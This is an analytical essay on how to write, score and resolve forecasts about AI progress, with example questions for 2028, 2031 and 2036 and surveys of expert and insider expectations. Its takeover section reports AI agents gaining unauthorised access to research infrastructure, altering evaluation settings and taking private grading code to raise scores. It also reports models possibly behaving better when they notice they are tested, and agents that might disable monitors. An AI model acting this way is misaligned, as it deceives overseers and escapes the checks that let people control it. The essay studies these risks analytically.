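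Kent proposed fixed meanings for words of probability, with "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points, but he never got his colleagues to adopt them. Some thought the numbers gave language a false precision. Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* to see how far people already agreed on what such words meant.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Policy officers' most common answer | Main range of answers |
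|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 90% | 75–99% |
| Probably | 75% | 70% | 50–90% |
| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 10–80% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 25–95% |

The analysts agreed fairly well on "probably", with 90% of them within ten points of the most common answer. But a reader at the low end would still take it to mean 50%, and one at the high end would take it to mean 90%. If the event did not happen, those two forecasts would get Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.81. Words about time were no clearer. About a fifth of the respondents thought "next few years" meant two to three years, and about a third thought two to five.

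### One prediction at three horizons

Testing the researcher's remark requires a different kind of question for each date, because some measures stay informative longer than others. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. A benchmark in use today may still be informative at the end of 2028 but probably won't be in 2031. Companies will still have customers and staff in 2031, so a question for that year can be about those. It is hard to say even which outcomes will matter in 2036.

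The probabilities in the next three tables are invented. In all three, a "deliberate slowdown" means that the three AI developers with the highest revenue are kept from training more capable models by laws, treaties or their own public commitments. This must last for at least six months in total between January 2027 and the question's date.

#### The end of 2028

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI's agents, working unaided, succeed at the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours |
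| Threshold | At least 80% of these tasks in any one calendar month |
| Date | By 31 December 2028 |
| Source | Figures that OpenAI publishes by 31 March 2029, using the same method as for October 2026, when the rate was 35% |
| If the source disappears | If OpenAI stops publishing the figure or changes the method, METR decides. The answer is yes if, by 31 March 2029, METR publishes a METR time horizon of at least 200 hours at 80% success for a model that existed by the end of 2028. If METR has published no time horizon since the start of 2028, the question is void |
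| Condition | Void if there is a deliberate slowdown |
| Probability | 65% |

OpenAI's figure covers real research tasks, so it is a better guide to this prediction than a tidy benchmark, but the company grades itself. The 200 hours in the fallback rule is roughly six hours multiplied by 33, because Naam's comparison put METR's figure at about 33 times the length of OpenAI's real tasks. That ratio could change a good deal by 2028, so the fallback is only a rough substitute.

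The source can be published up to three months after the deadline because events are often reported later than they happen. Without such a rule, people could argue over whether to count an 80% success rate that OpenAI reached in December 2028 and announced in February 2029.

#### The end of 2031

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | A company with very few researchers sells access to AI models that it trained from scratch, and releases at least one new model during 2031 |
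| Threshold | Sales of at least $10 billion in 2031, in 2026 dollars, with no more than 100 people working in research and engineering at any time that year, including contractors |
| Date | 31 December 2031 |
| Source | The company's audited accounts or stock exchange filings, published by 31 December 2032 |
| If the source disappears | If the company does not publish its sales or staff numbers, reports by at least two of Reuters, the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* decide. If fewer than two give the figures, the answer is no |
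| Condition | Void if there is a deliberate slowdown |
| Probability | 20% |

Anthropic has 5,300 employees. A company with no more than 100 researchers and engineers could hardly keep up with competitors of that size unless AI did most of its research. Without the words "trained from scratch", a small company could qualify by reselling someone else's model. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" like this among the common failures.

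A yes would be much stronger evidence than a no. Even if AI did nearly all the research at a company, the company might still employ thousands of people to check the work, or hire more people because research had become so productive. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong partly because cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans.

#### The end of 2036

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
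| Event | AI does its own research: it chooses the questions, runs the studies and decides what to build next, and progress would hardly slow if people stopped taking part |
| Threshold | This is true of nearly all the research that drives AI progress. People who only approve work for legal or safety reasons do not count as taking part |
| Date | 31 December 2036 |
| Source | A majority of three judges, who vote by 30 June 2037: the presidents of the Royal Society, the US National Academy of Engineering and the Association for Computing Machinery, or an AI researcher whom each appoints |
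| If the source disappears | If one judge is unavailable, the other two choose a replacement. If two are unavailable, the question is void |
| Condition | Void if the judges find that there was a deliberate slowdown |
| Probability | 45% |

This wording names the judges by office because people may die, retire or lose interest within ten years. The three organisations would have to agree beforehand. For a shorter bet, naming individuals is simpler. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

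A question writer can either settle every detail in advance or state a principle and a procedure for applying it later, as the LessWrong post *Systematizing Epistemics* describes. The second approach is better for questions about 2036 because nobody can foresee the details. Its drawback is that forecasters must also predict how the judges will vote, just as LEAP's panelists predict how their own panel will vote.

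#### The condition

A forecast with a condition says nothing about what happens if the condition fails. Suppose the researcher gives the 2036 event a 45% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance. Her overall probability is

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 10% = 38%.

She should publish all of these numbers. Governments might slow development precisely because AI was about to take over its own research, which would void the question in many of the cases where she had been nearly right.

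### Precise questions and broad ones

A precise question can fail to measure what the forecaster wants to know. Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, and its criteria include a score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and exploring every room in the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An AI could transform the economy without ever being tested on the game. Another criterion is passing a conversation test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), ended with the result "Ambiguous", probably because the contest was no longer held.

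A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, another LessWrong post, says it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve, on a technicality, differently from the fairly clear common-sense answer.

Broad wording also causes problems. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat for under $100. Near the deadline, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter.

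Cotra had a similar problem with one of her forecasts for 2026, that an AI would write a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she called the forecast ambiguous but beaten "in spirit". Separate questions about the proof and the writing would have avoided the ambiguity.

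She also noticed that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI. If the organisers of a set of forecasts keep only the questions with clean answers, they will have many about code and mathematics and few about judgement or dealing with people, and the results will make AI look more capable than it is at most work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out a related problem with earlier automated question writing: it relied on regular data such as weather and share prices, which limited the variety and usefulness of the questions.

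#### Several thresholds

Setting several thresholds, each harder than the last, reduces the damage if one is badly chosen. For each kind of task in her 2026 forecasts, Cotra chose an easier version she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She later decided her two thresholds for video were too close together.

The 2028 question could use three success rates. Suppose OpenAI's best month turns out to be 70%.

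| Threshold | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 65% success | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 80% success | 65% | No | 0.4225 |

A researcher who had answered only the question about 80% would look badly wrong, even though the rate had doubled since October 2026. If she had answered all three questions, her average score would be 0.155, and readers could see roughly how far off she was. The three results still count as one piece of evidence about her skill, because they all depend on the same number.

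#### A whole distribution

The interviewer can also ask for a full distribution. The researcher might give a 10% chance that the best month stays below 57%, a 50% chance that it stays below 86% and a 90% chance that it stays below 95%. If people later decide that 75% was the interesting threshold, they can estimate her forecast for it from those points.

When the unknown is a date, Adamczewski recommends publishing the years by which the event has a 20% and an 80% chance of having happened. Asking for both years and probabilities is worthwhile because the two forms of question gave very different dates in ESPAI.

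#### Smaller questions

Forecasters can also divide a large question into smaller ones. RAND gives the example of a planner who wants to know how to position NATO forces in Poland. The answer depends on whether Russia will invade Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania by 2027, which depends partly on how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the war in Ukraine.

For the 2036 question, the researcher could estimate the chance that AI chooses the research questions (70%), the chance that it also runs the studies if it chooses the questions (90%), and the chance that it also decides what to build next if it does both (70%). Their product is 44%, close to her original 45%. For each estimate after the first, she has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If she estimated each step on its own, the product would usually be too low, because an AI that can do one of these things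 can probably do the others.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Polymarket is a prediction market where people bet real money on yes-or-no questions. On 27 March 2026, after the leak about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a market opened on when the company would release the model, and people traded almost $3 million on it. According to Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos*, the answer would be yes only if Anthropic released Claude Mythos, or a model with all the features in the leak, by the date a bettor had chosen.

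On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable, a model from the same family with a different name. Soon afterwards the market's operators added a rule that a model would count if its official name included "Mythos" or Anthropic officially described it as "Mythos-class" or similar. Bettors who had chosen other dates were furious and argued that Fable was much more limited than the model in the leak. A day later, it was still unclear who would be paid.

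The original rules did not cover the release of a restricted version under another name, although the leak had reported Anthropic's fear that the model was too powerful for immediate release. The added rule created another problem by making the result depend partly on how Anthropic described its product. Metaculus' checklist advises against questions that depend on someone's choice of words, unless the words are formal or well defined.

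Polymarket calls such additions "clarifications". Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes one from the same month. On 1 June the company Strategy disclosed that it had sold bitcoin the week before. Polymarket's market on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May was still open, so Hunter Guo, a student in London, bought thousands of contracts that seemed almost certain to pay. Polymarket then explained that the news also had to come out by the deadline, and Guo lost $35,000.

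If traders on Polymarket dispute a result, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it, and those with more tokens have more votes. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis of a year of these votes, reported in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in nearly one dispute in five. Only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts go to a vote, but some are large. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put total trading on disputed events at about $972 million. The judges of a forecast should therefore have no stake in it, and the forecaster should name them before anyone knows the result.

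### Recording what everyone else expected

A forecast can follow all these rules and still be what outsiders expect, so the interviewer should also ask outsiders the same question that day and record their answers. For the 2028 question, the record might show that on 5 December 2026 the researcher answered 65%, while the median answer was 40% among 20 superforecasters and 15% among 300 members of the public. The interviewer should collect the outsiders' answers before publishing the researcher's, since a well-known insider's forecast can change other people's.

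If a forecasting site already has a suitable question, its current estimate is easy to copy. In October 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first "general AI" system was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. An insider who gave such a system an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030 would therefore agree with Metaculus forecasters, even if the forecast surprised most of the public.

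The record should include the spread as well as the median, and the number of forecasters or the amount of money traded. A single trader moved Manifold's market on Olympiad gold from 58% to 40%, so a price from a small market may be one person's opinion. A dated copy of the page is also worth keeping, because the platform may close. RAND opened its own public forecasting platform in 2024 and had closed it by 2026, before anyone could settle a five-year forecast made there.

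## Forecasts for the end of 2028

Some insiders expect four developments within about two years: AI that does most AI research, another jump in the training of base models, companies that keep their strongest models to themselves, and possibly an AI takeover. Most other people probably do not expect these so soon, though nobody appears to have asked them about the last three in these terms. The insiders mostly did not say how to test their forecasts or give numbers, so the wordings in the table are suggestions.

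| Development | What would count | Insiders' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | By 31 December 2028, an outside evaluator with access to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind reports that AI chooses, designs and runs most of the company's research projects | Above 50% before 2028, for a more demanding event |
| A jump in pretraining | By 31 December 2028, OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of 0.70 or less on the data it used in November 2026 | Not given |
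| Strongest models kept internal | On 31 December 2028, one of the same three companies has for at least six months been using a model stronger than any it offers the public | Not given |
| AI takeover | Before 2030, evaluators find an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (a warning sign) | "High" for a takeover by November 2029 |

### AI doing most AI research

The AI Futures Project made the most specific forecast in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather do research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo,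 who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

No company will dismiss its researchers to test this definition, so the table uses who chooses and runs the projects as the criterion. The forecasters used several methods to arrive at their date.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
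| Extend growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend growth in the research speed-up from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The 1.7 comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration there. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives 1.7 when added to the baseline of 1. Most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

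#### How fast Anthropic is progressing

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The measured speed-up on Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

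Differences within this range could decide whether a milestone is reached by the end of 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher requires four more years of progress at Anthropic's old pace, it would arrive in spring 2028 at three times that pace, around the end of 2028 at twice that pace, in autumn 2029 at 1.4 times, and in early 2030 at 1.3 times.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are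 plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is less sure how much AI contributed. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the company's. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

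In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong user suggests instead that Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration across the industry, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, and they are not. Another user, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), found that METR's chart also fits a single jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

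These objections make a further acceleration less likely, and they especially weaken the case for the February 2027 date. They matter less for the method that extrapolates AI's research taste, which only needs the present pace to continue. Its weakness is that it assumes higher scores on checkable tasks bring better judgement about which experiments to run.

#### OpenAI's figures and its March 2028 aim

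OpenAI gives some evidence about that judgement. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, so that the success rate follows an S-curve, the agents will reach 80% in about September 2027. But success varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the improvement may also have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

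People still came up with most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

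OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its "intern", which it declared finished in September, can do well-defined research under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled person several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Agents still rarely did high-level planning. To reach the 2028 goal, OpenAI's agents would need to become more reliable and take over part of that planning.

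OpenAI's overall progress has sped up much less than Anthropic's. On its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the field from late 2024. The figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

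#### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

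A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run the lab since August, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). Both accounts could be true, because the lab had released more models by then. But the October report contained measurements, while Kavukcuoglu did not say how large the effect was (unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026)). He was also explaining why Google had caught up with its rivals. The October report is the better evidence until the lab publishes newer figures.

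#### What LEAP's panel expects

LEAP has not published a forecast of superhuman AI researchers, so the expectation gap has to be inferred from related questions. The closest is about when AI will reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, which superforecasters expected in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. Someone who expected that milestone in 2030 is very unlikely to have expected AI to replace the world's best researchers in 2027.

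Those answers are already out of date, since newer models are probably close to that level. The panel's forecasts about hard programming went out of date even faster. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems, which the median expert in a late-2025 survey had not expected until the end of 2030. However, that score is based on only 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post noted that GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

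The same survey asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median forecaster in every group gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Experts expected the chance to reach 50% in 2032, superforecasters in 2033 and the public in 2031. Companies that small might need AI to do research as well as sales and accounting, so these forecasts also suggest that most panelists did not expect full automation by 2028.

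Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real research tasks supports the panel's caution, but the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI makes it quite likely that AI will carry out most specified research tasks by the end of 2028. The 2027 forecast and the wording in the table also require AI to choose the projects, which that evidence supports much less. An early sign would be researchers in several parts of OpenAI crediting AI with the main ideas behind a model released in 2027.

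#### The condition of no slowdown

Some deliberate slowing has already begun. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build future models for its first 14 days, except in safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

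A six-week delay at one company would not void a question that requires six months at three companies, though it could move a December 2027 result into 2028. A waiting period required by law would have a larger effect. If each new model had to wait 90 days before it could help with the next, there could be at most about four such steps a year, even if training took no time.

### A further jump in pretraining

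Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to reason or follow instructions. Companies measure how well it predicts by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text the model has not seen, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, then average the results. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 means 47%.

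On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's language models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The capability scores in the table use Anthropic's index and come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's proposal for an AI speed limit.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
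|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| The model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could "conceivably" produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, but he gave no probability. He argues by analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's staff had given open problems to its models for more than a year before a slightly better base model suddenly began to solve them. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, so a better model might find many of those too.

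Whether loss falls to 0.70 by the end of 2028 depends largely on whether the recent pace continues. In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster rate, but the slower rate would take about 2.7 years and miss the end of 2028.

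The acceleration may have an ordinary cause. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem in early 2026 let it apply two years of research at once and use computing power it had not yet exploited. Pachocki's account is partly consistent with this. He attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, but adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

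The measurements have problems too. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The test dataset is also small.

A lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because it was later trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees this mismatch with capability as a drawback of using it to limit development. For the same reason, a forecast of a pretraining jump needs its own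 test and should not be used as a forecast of capability.

The next few base models should help show which explanation is right. If OpenAI was mainly working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly during 2027. If AI is now finding better methods, OpenAI's loss should keep falling at least as fast, and other companies' losses should do the same. There is an early hint from Anthropic, whose unreleased November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

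### The strongest models kept for internal use

That November model is one of three that Anthropic has used internally since August without releasing them. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

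Axios gave no probabilities, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. Companies have always used models before selling them, so the table requires the difference between what a company uses and what it sells to last six months.

Until recently, Anthropic's internal models seem to have been only slightly ahead of its public ones. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models on METR's chart had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the index's current growth of 29 points a year. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, but released a model of the same class with added safeguards in June. If that precedent holds, the present pause may last for months but end long before the end of 2028.

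Competition discourages a long pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that holds back gives customers a reason to leave and loses revenue it needs for its next model. But a company whose models speed up its own research might gain more from using them than from selling them, especially if computing power is scarce. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic to Axios do not settle whether companies will hold models back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

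If Anthropic has released neither the November model nor a stronger one by the middle of 2027, a lasting gap between unreleased and public models will look much more likely. That gap would also make forecasting harder, because outsiders who judge progress by public models would have outdated information. This has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic estimated its speed-up at about 1.7 in a report on a public model, while METR's estimate was 1.9 once it included unreleased models.

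### An AI takeover within three years

In November Paul Christiano, whose 8% forecast for Olympiad gold had turned out too low, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. An AI that pursues high scores may score better by controlling the people and computers that assign them than by doing the work.

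"High risk" is as vague as the "serious possibility" in Kent's intelligence estimate. Many people would call a 10% chance of losing control to AI a high risk but a 10% chance of rain low. Christiano's three-year period ends in November 2029, eleven months after the other deadlines in this group.

Some of what he fears has happened on a small scale. During a cybersecurity evaluation on 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the company's research infrastructure. By OpenAI's account, they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This is good evidence that agents will break rules to improve a score. But OpenAI kept control, and a takeover would also require agents to overcome people's attempts to stop them.

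Amodei thinks the danger depends heavily on what developers and governments do. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks] very small". Developers can test models before using them, monitor them closely, admit outside evaluators and delay a model that fails. Anthropic's automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, provides some evidence for his optimism. The company's small Haiku 5.5 model scores 3.19, while its much larger Fable 5.2 scores 2.67. But Kaplan cautions that stronger models are more likely to notice that they are being tested, so they may score better partly because they behave better when observed.

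thezvi objects that Amodei mostly asserts that AI can be built safely and does not explain how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. This is a serious gap in the argument. Amodei also has a commercial reason to believe that careful companies can continue. Still, he and Christiano could agree about much of the danger, since "very small" applies only if people make the right choices and Christiano may expect them not to.

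The risk of an AI takeover depends on the chance that AI becomes capable of taking over and the chance that it then does so. To use invented numbers, someone who puts the first at 60% by November 2029 and the second at 25% gets a total risk of 15%. Someone who thinks the capability has a 10% chance of arriving by then, and safeguards a 5% chance of failing, gets 0.5%. These estimates differ by a factor of 30, though neither person holds an extreme view on both parts. Evidence about automated research bears mainly on the first part, and evidence about monitoring and alignment on the second.

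No survey has used the same wording. The nearest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. A takeover is a broader event, because it need not kill anyone, but any high probability of one within three years would still be far above the sceptics' figure for the rest of the century.

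Nobody could usefully score Christiano's forecast if it came true, and three years without the event would not refute a risk of 15%. The warning sign in the table is better to forecast because evaluators could find such an AI before it did any harm. They could look for an earlier sign during 2027 by testing whether agents that cheat on a task also try to disable the system that monitors them. Christiano's view will become more credible if the agents do try and newer models succeed more often. Evidence that newer models cheat less, even when they have no sign that anyone is watching, would support Amodei's view.

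## Forecasts for 2031 and 2036

Forecasts for 2028 are mostly about what a few AI companies will build, while those for 2031 and 2036 are more often about economic growth, jobs, electricity, medicine and the risk of a disaster. The later forecasts come mainly from expert panels with few members from frontier labs. Most of these panels gave forecasts for 2030, 2040 or 2050. The dates below are the panels' own, so a figure for 2030 is only a rough guide to 2031.

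### About 2031: growth and jobs

Most forecasters expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 and the US economy to grow at about its usual rate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast the economy without assuming any particular level of AI, and again assuming AI had reached one of three levels by the end of 2030. The last column gives the economists' median forecast for yearly growth in output per hour worked, which has recently been 1.9%.

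| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability | Productivity growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.5% |
| Rapid | Surpass all freelance programmers and paralegals; do years of research in months or days; help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.2% |

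Each probability is the chance that a panel of experts would judge that scenario the best match, which avoids LEAP's confusion between a probability and a share of votes. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%, so the public considered rapid progress more likely than either group of professionals did.

The groups' median forecasts for GDP growth hardly differ for the 2020s and move apart only for the 2040s.

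| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 3.3% seems low for an economy with AI that outperforms people at most tasks, especially since an ability counts in these scenarios only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Part of the explanation is that the forecast covers 2025 to 2029, while the scenario describes the end of 2030. If growth was 2.4% in both 2025 and 2026, an average of 3.3% requires 3.9% in each of the next three years. The economists' most common explanation was that companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and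 shortages of energy and chips.

Some insiders expect much more disruption. In 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Karger's economists expected 5% in 2030, or 6% if progress is rapid. They also expected some people to leave the workforce, and the unemployment rate excludes those people. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62% now to 55% in 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI.

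Anthropic, Amodei's company, has since published three scenarios for 2030. According to Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*, yearly growth reaches 5.4% in the middle scenario and 15.4% in the extreme one. Overall unemployment in the extreme scenario is 11.9%, and The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) reports that workers' share of national income falls from about 60% to 45.2%. Karger's economists forecast a similar share, 45%, but for 2050 and only if AI progresses rapidly. Anthropic gave its scenarios no probabilities, so nobody can score them for accuracy.

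Anthropic also surveyed American adults in August, and the median answer was close to its middle scenario, in which the economy is about 8% larger by 2030. If people were comparing 2030 with today, that is growth of only about 2% a year, which agrees with the ordinary growth that the public expected in Karger's survey. If they were comparing it with a 2030 without AI, the two surveys seem to conflict.

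#### What the economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in their forecasts of AI's economic effects was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. They were testing the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people mostly disagree about how capable AI will become, and did so by separating the two sources of variation in the forecasts.

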